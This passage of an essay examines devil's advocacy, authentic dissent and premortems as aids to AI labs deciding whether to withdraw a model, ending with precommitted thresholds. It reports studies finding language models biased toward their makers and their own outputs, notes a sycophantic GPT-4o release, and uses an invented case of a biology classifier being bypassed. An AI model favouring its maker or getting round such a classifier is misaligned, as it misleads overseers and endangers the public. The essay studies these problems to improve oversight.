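David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan reported the best-known comparison in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). They gave small groups of business students a company case study and asked for a strategy. Groups using devil's advocacy split in two. One half wrote down its recommendations and the assumptions behind them, the other half criticised these, and the first half revised them until both halves could accept the result. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the other half wrote a rival plan from opposing assumptions. The remaining groups used the consensus approach, talking until they agreed.

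Both structured methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

The structured groups seem to have done better because they used more of what their members knew. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's answer with the answers its members had given alone. Groups using either structured method beat the average of their members, while consensus groups didn't. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) followed middle managers over repeated sessions and found that groups decided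 better and faster as they got used to a method. A lab should therefore practice the method it plans to use before an emergency arises.

Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments available by 1990 in a meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. This research usually compares the two methods with an expert's recommendation that nobody challenges. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past studies found both methods better. An unchallenged recommendation is a weak baseline, but a hurried incident meeting may well be no better, because one engineer often explains the problem and proposes the fix while everyone else listens.

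The evidence doesn't settle whether a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a messy planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans than groups using dialectical inquiry. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran a simulated company, and dialectical inquiry gave better long-term results and left people more satisfied. For a lab in a hurry, the stronger argument for a devil's advocate is probably that it needs one spare person, whereas dialectical inquiry needs a second planning team.

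Neither method is likely to help much with estimating a number, such as the probability *p* that a reported flaw is real. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes a forecasting experiment by Janet Sniezek in which groups using a dialectic procedure cut their error by 1.3 percent, consensus groups by 0.8 percent, and groups that let one member decide by 7.5 percent. The groups were small and consisted of undergraduates, so the exact figures don't matter much, but the dialectic procedure clearly did little to improve their forecasts.

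Arguing can also do damage. When De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of work teams, they found that teams with more disagreement tended to perform worse, even when they disagreed about the task rather than personalities. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn, pooled 116 studies and found that the link between task disagreement and poor performance mostly disappeared. Most of these studies are correlational, and teams that are already failing probably argue more.

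### Nemeth's case against role-playing

The experiments described so far compare an assigned critic with no critic, but Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared assigned critics with sincere ones. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), she and her colleagues asked participants how much compensation an injured person should get. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design. Each participant read messages, written by the experimenters, that seemed to come from three other people. Two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups the third agreed as well, and in others he argued for a high award. Participants learned either that this was his real opinion or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

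The devil's advocate and the authentic dissenter made identical arguments, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the person making them. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, while those who had faced an authentic dissenter thought about both sides.

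*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured how many solutions people proposed and how good they were. It compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whom participants knew to agree privately with the assigned position, one they knew to disagree with it, and one whose private view they didn't know. Participants did better with the authentic dissenter than with any of the devil's advocates.

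Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar gap among 201 employees and managers in *Productive conflict in group decision making*. They put the participants into groups of three. In some groups everyone had privately favoured the same option, and in others one member had favoured a different one. Half of the groups also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how much each group sought information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important part of the reason, since a group that feels sure of itself sees little need to check.

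A later experiment suggests that a real dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates, with the facts divided as in Stasser and Titus's student election. Groups whose members all started by favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often, even if every member's first choice was wrong. They did better still if one member had favoured the right candidate from the start.

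Nemeth sets out her reasoning in an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Put together with her experiments, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dissent helps a group mainly by making its members rethink, and only partly by supplying new facts.
2. People rethink when they meet someone who sincerely believes they are wrong. Nemeth compares this to "a smack on the head".
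3. A group that knows its critic is acting hasn't met such a person. Its members can't change the critic's mind, and the critic has no belief to defend.
4. After hearing the critic out, the members feel that they have considered the other side, and become more confident in a view they never seriously questioned.
5. An assigned critic is therefore a poor substitute for a real one, and may be worse than no critic at all.

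The evidence for preferring a real dissenter is good, though much of it comes from Nemeth's own laboratory. *Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019), a later review, reaches the same conclusion, but Nemeth co-wrote it. The evidence that an assigned critic may be worse than none is much weaker. It relies on the thoughts participants listed, whereas people in Schweiger's groups and in the studies in Schwenk's meta-analysis made better decisions with an assigned critic than without one. The tasks also differed, since Schweiger's critics wrote a detailed critique that the other half of the group had to deal with, while Nemeth's participants read a few messages and could ignore them.

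Giving the job to someone who already disagrees is a good response to Nemeth, but it may work less well than letting that person disagree without an assigned role. In her experiment with Brown and Rogers, a devil's advocate whom everyone knew to hold the assigned view still did worse than someone who just disagreed. The official role may itself make a sincere objection sound like a performance. If an engineer opposes a withdrawal, the chair should give her time and access to the evidence and let her speak in her own name, without announcing her as the devil's advocate.

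Another reply is to make the role harder to do half-heartedly. Nemeth herself praises an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, which writes a memo against each purchase after deciding on it. In her interview with Schlitz, she says the memo takes several days and the writer has to defend it under questioning. She calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. The practice somewhat resembles a premortem, in which the group assumes that its decision has already failed. A lab that has to act by evening can't spend days on a memo, but a critic can write one page.

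*Conviction by Proxy*, from Before the Meeting, defends a different substitute, in which a facilitator reads out doubts that people have submitted anonymously. Someone really holds each doubt, so the group has less excuse to dismiss it as theatre. But if the decider asks a follow-up question, the person who could answer it would have to give up their anonymity.

### Israel's permanent critics

Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent devil's advocate for decades. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli intelligence had seen the troops gathering, but its senior analysts were convinced that Egypt wasn't ready for war. Afterwards, the service set up a small review unit to argue against prevailing intelligence assessments. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, which is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

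The arrangement was excellent on paper. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit employed experienced officers whom the analysts respected. Its memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers.

The unit also seems to have done its job before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, a Times of Israel article relaying a Channel 12 report, says that the unit's head challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations. He made this case in papers sent to senior military and political leaders on September 21 and 26, in a speech on September 26, and the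 next day at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to emphasise how clearly he had warned people. Official reviews describe the failure more broadly. Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) notes that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published the findings of an internal review in February 2025. The Associated Press reported that the review found the military had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its capabilities. IDF's *Early Warning Revisited*, a study on the military's website, blames both the intelligence services and the senior command for failing to notice that their ideas about deterring Hamas no longer fit the facts.

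Part of the explanation may be that leaders had learned to expect disagreement from this unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes against 90 percent of wrong assessments and 80 percent of right ones. A warning then raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 5 percent to only about 5.6 percent. The warning's content could have been stronger evidence, but it was less precise than it looks in hindsight. It forecast that Hamas would "soon" start some kind of confrontation, which gave commanders little to check.

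Israel failed to anticipate Hamas's attack even though it also had an authentic dissenter. A sergeant in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, emailed senior intelligence officers in late September or early October to warn that the attack plan was no longer only on paper. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that two weeks before the attack the commander of Unit 8200 circulated a letter warning that the mistake of 1973 could recur.

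The objections were both assigned and authentic, and they reached senior people, but nobody seems to have been obliged to deal with them. The Times of Israel mentions no reply to the unit's papers. If commanders had been required to write down why they still thought Hamas was deterred, and what sign would change their minds, the sergeant's report about the attack plan might have counted as that sign. This is speculation, and a determined commander could still have written a bad answer.

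### Language models as critics

An AI critic would solve some of the problems people have in the role. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and always being the antagonist is hard on a colleague. A language model can produce objections at any hour and has no working relationships to protect. If Nemeth is right, though, it should be an especially weak critic, because nobody in the room thinks it believes its objections.

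Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate with 120 groups. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from a separate prediction program that was often wrong. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, criticised either the program's recommendation or the group's majority view. It either asked a few questions at the start or kept responding throughout the discussion.

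The critic that kept arguing against the program's recommendation improved accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations. This effect is small and, with four versions tested and a p-value of 0.047, could easily be luck. Criticising the majority, as a devil's advocate normally does, had no significant effect on how well groups used the program's advice. People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a lab that judged its critics by how people felt about the meetings might get rid of a useful one.

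AI systems assigned to argue the other side seem less effective when some group members outrank others. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups, each with three people playing senior staff and one playing a junior who preferred a different option. In one condition, the AI posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. The juniors felt less isolated and their average satisfaction rose from 3.79 to 4.92, but across the experiment about 80 percent of decisions still matched the seniors' preference.

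In another condition, the junior could privately send an objection to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. The researchers expected this to protect juniors, but juniors' average rating of psychological safety fell from 4.25 without AI to 3.17 because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A follow-up discussion of the experiment, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), gives the same explanation. A lab should therefore not pass an engineer's warning through a chatbot to make it safer to raise, because colleagues would no longer hear it from someone who believes it, which is the advantage a real dissenter has over an assigned critic.

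The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 138 groups of three strangers a hiring decision in which each person held some private facts. In the assisted groups, GPT-5 read the chat but was not given the right answer. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 percent of groups with the model's help, compared with 32.6 percent without it.

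This is a large improvement, but the devil's advocate may not have caused it. Groups got all three kinds of help together, and the summaries and prompts may account for most of the gain. The measure also counted only unanimous correct votes, and groups with the model's help were much more likely to be unanimous, so some may have gained the last vote without understanding the problem any better. Still, Córdova and colleagues found that groups shared more private facts about the best candidate when the model addressed everyone together (2.3 on average, against 1.7 with no model). In a lab's emergency, a model may be more useful for prompting the quiet person from customer support to share what they know than for writing a case for the opposition.

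### When the critic comes from the same lab

An AI lab would naturally use its own model as the critic, because the model is already on the lab's computers and confidential details of a jailbreak wouldn't have to leave the lab. Anthropic has had Claude review one of its risk reports. But a model might judge the company that made it more leniently, and several recent studies suggest that some do.

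Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable when the story concerned their own maker. The study found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale from 0 (no loyalty) to 1 (complete loyalty), xAI's models scored 0.15. A reader would not notice a tilt this small in a single answer, but it could matter when a decision is close. *Value Leakage* (2026) found a similarly small effect in forecasts. Claude Opus 4.7 gave about a 3.2 percent higher probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035 when the question mentioned Anthropic, while Google's Gemini leaned against its own maker.

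Models also favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias. This matters if the lab asks its model to criticise an incident summary that the model wrote.

Switching to another model from the same family isn't enough. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments by having models from four families judge each other's answers, but never their own. Models still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in their own family than from other judges. The researchers link much of this preference to familiarity, since text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict.

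Telling the model that it works for someone else wouldn't help much either. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models that were told they were a competitor's began to prefer that competitor, so the lab might just replace one bias with another.

None of these studies tested a model on a real deployment or rollback decision, and it is hard to predict which way a critic loyal to the lab would lean. It might play down the danger to protect the lab's revenue, or it might support an unnecessary rollback because the lab's leaders seemed to favour it. A model could also share the fault under discussion. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, was too ready to agree with people, so it would have been a very poor critic of its own release.

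A lab can reduce these problems by running another developer's downloadable model on its own machines, which also keeps the details private. It should ask for the case against each option separately, since presentation can affect judges' verdicts. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4 percent of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Most importantly, the lab should ask the model for questions and tests instead of a verdict. If the model suggests checking whether the jailbreak also works on the previous version, an engineer can run the check and get a result that doesn't depend on the model's bias.

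### A version that fits into an hour

The procedure below combines the parts with the best support. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the experiments behind it mostly involved students or strangers with nothing at stake. Someone other than the decision-maker should chair it. If the reported danger is severe, the lab can switch off the affected function while the group talks.

| Minutes | Who acts | What they do |
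|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Everyone except the decider | Privately write down which response they favour, how sure they are, and anything the others may not know |
| 10–25 | The critic | Studies the evidence and writes up to three objections |
| 25–35 | A supporter of the leading option, then the critic | The supporter explains the plan in two minutes, and the critic answers without interruption |
| 35–50 | The whole group | Discusses the objections, with the decider speaking last |
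| 50–60 | The decider | Chooses a response and answers the objections in writing |

The chair uses the private notes to pick a critic who disagrees with the majority. If most people want to withdraw the model and one engineer wants to patch it, she is the critic and argues her own view. If the majority wants to leave the model up, the critic is someone who wants to take it down. If several people disagree with the majority, the chair should prefer whoever has seen the evidence first-hand. If nobody disagrees, the chair assigns someone from a list drawn up in advance, ideally a person whose team neither built the model nor sells it, and tells the group that the role is assigned. The decider then judges the objections on their content and doesn't count them as a vote.

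The critic may see everything the decider sees, including the raw conversations, the failed attempts to reproduce the problem and the list of affected customers. They may also phone anyone in the company and use an AI model to look for gaps. The chair withholds the tally of opinions until people have shared their facts. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010) that people pay less attention to the facts once they know what everyone else prefers.

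The decider answers each objection in a dissent record, which can be very short but must include the evidence that would reverse the decision and a time to review it. Suppose the critic opposes withdrawing a model because the jailbreak worked in only two of forty attempts and three hospitals depend on the model. The decider might reply that two successes justify withdrawal because an attacker can keep trying, that the hospitals will keep access through a restricted version, and that the model will return if the retrained classifier blocks all forty attempts. The critic then knows which test to run, and the engineers can start on it that evening.

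## Imagining that the decision has failed

In a premortem, the members of a group assume that their plan has already failed, and each of them lists reasons why. The whole group therefore challenges the plan, whereas a devil's advocate has to oppose everyone else in the room. The psychologist Gary Klein set out the best-known version in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to speak, and a person who lists reasons for failure in a premortem is only following instructions.

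A premortem uses prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. This separates it from some similar practices. A risk register is a running list of things that might go wrong, usually with a likelihood and a responsible person for each, and a premortem can supply entries for it. In a scenario exercise, people practise responding to an invented event, such as a theft of model weights, without knowing how it will end, whereas in a premortem they know the outcome and look for its causes. A post-incident review also works backwards from a bad outcome, but one that actually happened.

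### Klein's procedure

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the leader has recorded them all.
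5. After the meeting, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

Writing before anyone speaks keeps people's opinions independent, as with the testers' separate verdicts. In a lab, the decider should probably read their list aloud last, even though Klein has the project manager go first.

Klein describes a project to give military planners new software for air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Members of the group had known about both the problem and its solution without sharing them, much like the undisclosed facts in Stasser and Titus's student election. The example is a good one, but Klein chose it to promote his own method.

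### More reasons, less confidence, better decisions

Klein also writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%," citing an experiment in *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. The experiment doesn't support the word "correctly". Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones may be trivial.

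The stronger claim has spread anyway. EFCOG, an association of contractors at American nuclear sites, recommended premortems to its members in 2017. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* restates the result as an increase of up to 30 percent in the ability to identify risks.

Later researchers examined quality. For *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2016), Gallop, Willy and Bischoff put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Half used a premortem and half ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges, who didn't know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. According to Collins, the premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at spotting the rare, severe problems that planners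 had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes a similar result from an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa with 111 auditors, who identified more and better fraud risks with a premortem than by brainstorming. So there is decent evidence that premortems help people think of more reasons, and some evidence that they help people think of better ones.

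Premortems also make people less confident in the plan. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested this in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They had 178 students assess a university's plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Some did a premortem, and others critiqued the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only the cons, or served as a control group. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then thought of solutions, their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so it is unclear whether the students had improved it or just felt better about it.

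*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found that imagining failure lowered confidence, in a study of 53 students judging a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had succeeded did not differ in confidence from the control group. However, lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident. A decision-maker who is rightly 90 percent sure that a jailbreak is real, for example, gains nothing by becoming 70 percent sure.

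Labs care about the third possible effect, better decisions, but nobody has really shown it. The expert judges in the torpedo experiment preferred the changes that the premortem teams made to the plan, but they were judging a plan on paper. The closest thing to a test of results involved 52 Army cadets doing timed field exercises. Teams that held a premortem committed fewer fouls and were less likely to get stuck on one approach than teams using a standard military method. This is encouraging, though running an obstacle course is very different from making a decision about a model with millions of users.

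The largest set of studies, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), is less encouraging. Its three preregistered studies and a pilot had 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made people less confident but no more likely to act to improve their results. They also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so groups may behave differently.

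In a related study, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*. The students weren't told to imagine that they had already failed, so the result provides little direct evidence about premortems, but it is a reason to be wary of small studies in this area.

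### Why an urgent choice needs two

Klein designed the premortem for projects, where a team has one plan and can usually improve or delay it. A lab with a possibly unsafe model on the market has no neutral option, because leaving the model up and pulling it can both go badly. If the group imagines only one of these choices failing, it will think of reasons to make the other. For example, imagining only that the model stayed up and harm followed will lead the group to many reasons to pull it. Whoever chooses which failure to imagine therefore has a lot of influence over the decision.

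The threshold *W*/*D* from the first section shows how this happens. Suppose the chance *p* of a serious flaw is 1 percent, and the group first estimates the harm *W* from withdrawal at 1 and the harm *D* from leaving a faulty model up at 50. The threshold is then 2 percent, so the model should stay up. A premortem about leaving it up leads the group to raise *D* to about 200, which lowers the threshold to 0.5 percent, so they should now withdraw the model. But nobody has thought equally hard about *W*. A second premortem, about a mistaken withdrawal, might reveal that several hospitals depend on the model and that *W* is really 4, which puts the threshold back at 2 percent. With different numbers, withdrawal would still be the right choice after the second premortem.

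The second premortem should allow for two endings. In one, the alarm was false. In the other, the flaw was real, but losing the model hurt users more than the flaw would have. The first ending leads people to question *p*, and the second leads them to question *W*.

Klein has since arrived at a similar idea. According to a summary of Psychology Today's *Double-Barreled Pre-Mortems*, the ordinary method encourages people to focus on avoiding risk. ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course that Klein teaches, includes a "double-barreled" version for balancing risk against inaction. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the double-barreled version.

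A lab also needs to hold both premortems before the decider chooses, and preferably before the decider has a favourite. The management writers Koller and Lovallo hold theirs after the decision to go ahead and don't intend it to change that decision. *When deciding creates overconfidence* (Boyle, Russo and Kim, 2025) links overconfidence to a bias that makes people distort new information while they are still deciding.

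### Twenty minutes on a bypassed classifier

In this invented example, a researcher emails a lab at 4 p.m. to say that an odd way of phrasing questions gets past the classifier that screens biology requests to its released model. Nobody at the lab has reproduced this yet. The decider must choose a response by 6 p.m. Five people join a call: the engineer who maintains the classifier, a biologist, a security analyst, someone from customer support, and a person from an unrelated team. EFCOG calls this last kind of person a "wild card" and values them for challenging the status quo. An incident manager chairs, and the decider listens.

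| Minutes | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The chair states the known facts and the deadline |
| 2–5 | Everyone silently explains why leaving the model up led to serious harm |
| 5–8 | Everyone silently explains why pulling the model was a mistake |
| 8–14 | People take turns reading out one reason from each list |
| 14–17 | Each person marks the two reasons on each list that matter most and that someone can check by 5:30 |
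| 17–20 | The chair gives each chosen check to a named person |

Half of the group should write the two lists in the opposite order, so that people's first thoughts don't all go to the same story. Gandhi found a tendency to blame outside events, so the chair also asks everyone for at least one cause that the lab could have prevented. An explanation such as "a brilliant attacker got lucky" may be true, but the group can't check it by 5:30.

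| Assumed decision | Imagined cause of failure | Check before 5:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Model stayed up | The trick also worked on the most dangerous questions, which nobody had tried | The biologist runs it on the lab's restricted test questions and grades the answers |
| Model stayed up | Other users had found the trick weeks earlier | The analyst searches the past month's logs for the same phrasing |
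| Model stayed up | The patch blocked the researcher's wording but not similar wordings | The engineer tries 40 variants on the patched classifier |
| Model pulled | The researcher's account was exempt from the classifier, so there was no bypass | The engineer looks up the account and repeats the test on an ordinary one |
| Model pulled | The answers were wrong, or no better than a textbook | The biologist's grading covers this too |
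| Model pulled | A public health team lost the model during an outbreak | Support phones the largest biology customers |

The account check takes about five minutes and could end the emergency. Suppose the account is ordinary and the trick works. The biologist finds that two of 20 answers would really help someone dangerous, nine of the 40 variants get past the patch, and the logs contain no sign of anyone else using it. Support learns that one public health team needs the model that night. The decider restricts biology questions to vetted users, adds the health team to that group, and leaves the rest of the model available. If the account had turned out to be exempt and the trick had failed on an ordinary one, the decider should have left the whole model available. A lab that has written down its thresholds for action in advance can compare the results with them.

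### Vivid stories, unused lists and short deadlines

One worry about premortems is that people will start to believe their own stories. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll had people imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election, and they then thought that candidate more likely to win. Knowing a real outcome has a similar effect, as Fischhoff found with people who read about the Gurkha war. *Hindsight bias* summarises an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Only 24 percent of those who knew just what the city had known said it should have, compared with 57 percent of those who also knew that the flood had happened. Warning people who knew about the flood of the bias made no real difference, since 56 percent of them still found the city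 negligent.

A lab should therefore not rely on telling people to stay calm. Asking them to imagine the opposite outcome is more promising. According to Kellogg School of Management (2012), the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs think that explaining how things could have turned out differently may counteract hindsight bias, which is another argument for the second premortem. The two stories may not cancel out, however, because an engineered epidemic is easier to picture than a hospital's slow week. People can also invent a plausible story of disaster whether or not the classifier is broken, so the story is not evidence that it is. It would therefore help if everyone wrote down their estimate of *p* before the exercise and changed it only when a check came back.

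Some increase in worry may still be right, particularly about *D*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which researchers showed hospitality managers only six of the twelve causes on a list of causes of a problem. The managers should have assigned the missing causes' probability to "all other", but they moved very little of it there. People neglect causes that aren't listed, and a premortem lists more of them.

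There is better evidence for the complaint that teams make lists and then ignore them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams of game developers, which listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned overcomplicated designs, yet few teams simplified theirs. Long lists may be part of the problem. EFCOG counted 1,232 risks from 39 premortems, and in the projects that later graded their risks, about 40 percent were rated low. To deal with this, its members have everyone vote for their top three and write a response under each risk. Process Excellence Network, a trade publication, similarly advises teams to tackle the two or three most serious items first. In the lab's version, reasons that nobody can check and that wouldn't change the decision are dropped by minute 17, and each remaining reason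 has a person's name beside it.

A written list can also leak, and people who expect a leak will water down what they write. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who proposed premortems for American national security policy, therefore suggest keeping no written record. That seems wrong for a lab, because without a record nobody can later find out whether anyone did the checks. The chair can instead record the reasons without attributing them, and put names only on the checks.

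The nuclear contractors' premortems took about three hours on average, which would be too long here, but they were planning whole construction projects. McDermott (2023), who once worked for Klein, says a premortem takes under 30 minutes, including two minutes for writing. The Army cadets' premortems didn't lengthen their planning. If only one engineer is awake, she can write both lists herself. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group, although with 43 students they could easily have missed one. If the danger may be too great to wait even 20 minutes, the lab can switch off biology answers first and then hold the two premortems on whether to switch them back on.

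## Criteria fixed before the emergency

When the biologist in that example reports that two of 20 answers would meaningfully help someone dangerous, the decider still has to judge whether two is too many. People's judgments will tend to follow whether they already want the model kept up or taken down. A lab can avoid some of this argument during an emergency by having it beforehand and writing down a precommitted criterion, a rule that ties certain evidence to a certain action.

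A complete criterion has four parts: evidence, threshold, action and default. For example, the evidence might be a biologist's grades of the model's answers to 50 restricted questions, asked using the reported jailbreak. The threshold might be three answers that would help someone build a weapon, and the action might be to withdraw the model within an hour. The default applies if nobody has decided by the deadline. If the grading isn't finished two hours after the report arrives, engineers might limit biology questions to vetted users until it is. Another lab might leave the model alone until someone has reproduced the jailbreak. The default deserves as much argument as the threshold, because the grading may well be unfinished at the deadline.

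A guideline leaves at least one of the four parts open. "Take appropriate measures if the risk becomes severe" is a guideline because it specifies neither the evidence nor the measures. A rule is a criterion rather than a guideline only if two engineers who disagree about withdrawing a model can still agree on whether the evidence meets it.

The UK Government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) advised labs to specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each one, and be prepared to pause if those protections weren't in place. Labs have partly done so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its member companies have published frameworks covering advanced cyber threats, and that such frameworks include capability thresholds that trigger more scrutiny or stronger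 safeguards. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

### When withdrawal is worth its cost

The threshold *W*/*D* assumed that withdrawing a model prevents all of the harm *D* that a serious flaw would cause. Usually it won't, because an attacker may switch to another company's model or may already have the answers they wanted. Let *a* be the share of *D* that withdrawal would avert. Leaving the model up still causes an expected harm of *p* × *D*, but withdrawing it now costs *W* plus the part of the harm that withdrawal can't prevent. Withdrawal is therefore better when

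*W* + *p* × (1 − *a*) × *D* < *p* × *D*

which simplifies to

*p* > *W* / (*a* × *D*)

The lab should withdraw the model when the probability of serious harm exceeds the cost of withdrawal divided by the harm that withdrawal would avert.

Suppose withdrawing a model for three days causes its users 6 units of harm, a serious flaw would cause 600 units over the same period, and withdrawal would avert half of that. The threshold for withdrawal is then a 2 percent chance of such a flaw (6 divided by 300). These numbers are invented, and the threshold is very sensitive to them.

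| Change to the example | Withdraw if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The flaw would do ten times as much harm | 0.2% |
| Five times as much depends on the model | 10% |
| Withdrawal averts 5 percent of the harm, because other models are nearly as useful to attackers | 20% |
| Withdrawal averts 1 percent of the harm | Never |

Informed people could easily differ by a factor of three in either direction on both *W* and *D*. In this example, those differences alone put the threshold anywhere from 0.2 to 18 percent. The lab therefore can't leave the decision to the formula, but people can discuss most of these estimates before anything goes wrong. For example, customer support can list in advance the hospitals that rely on a model. If the lab leaves *W* and *D* until the emergency, people will be tempted to adjust them to get the answer they already prefer.

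Adding a milder option greatly raises the threshold for full withdrawal. Suppose that limiting biology questions to vetted users sacrifices only 0.6 units and averts 240 of the 300 units that full withdrawal would. This restriction is worth imposing whenever *p* is above 0.25 percent. Full withdrawal averts another 60 units but sacrifices another 5.4, so it is worth the extra loss only above 9 percent. A lab that compared withdrawal only with doing nothing would pull the model much too soon, at 2 percent.

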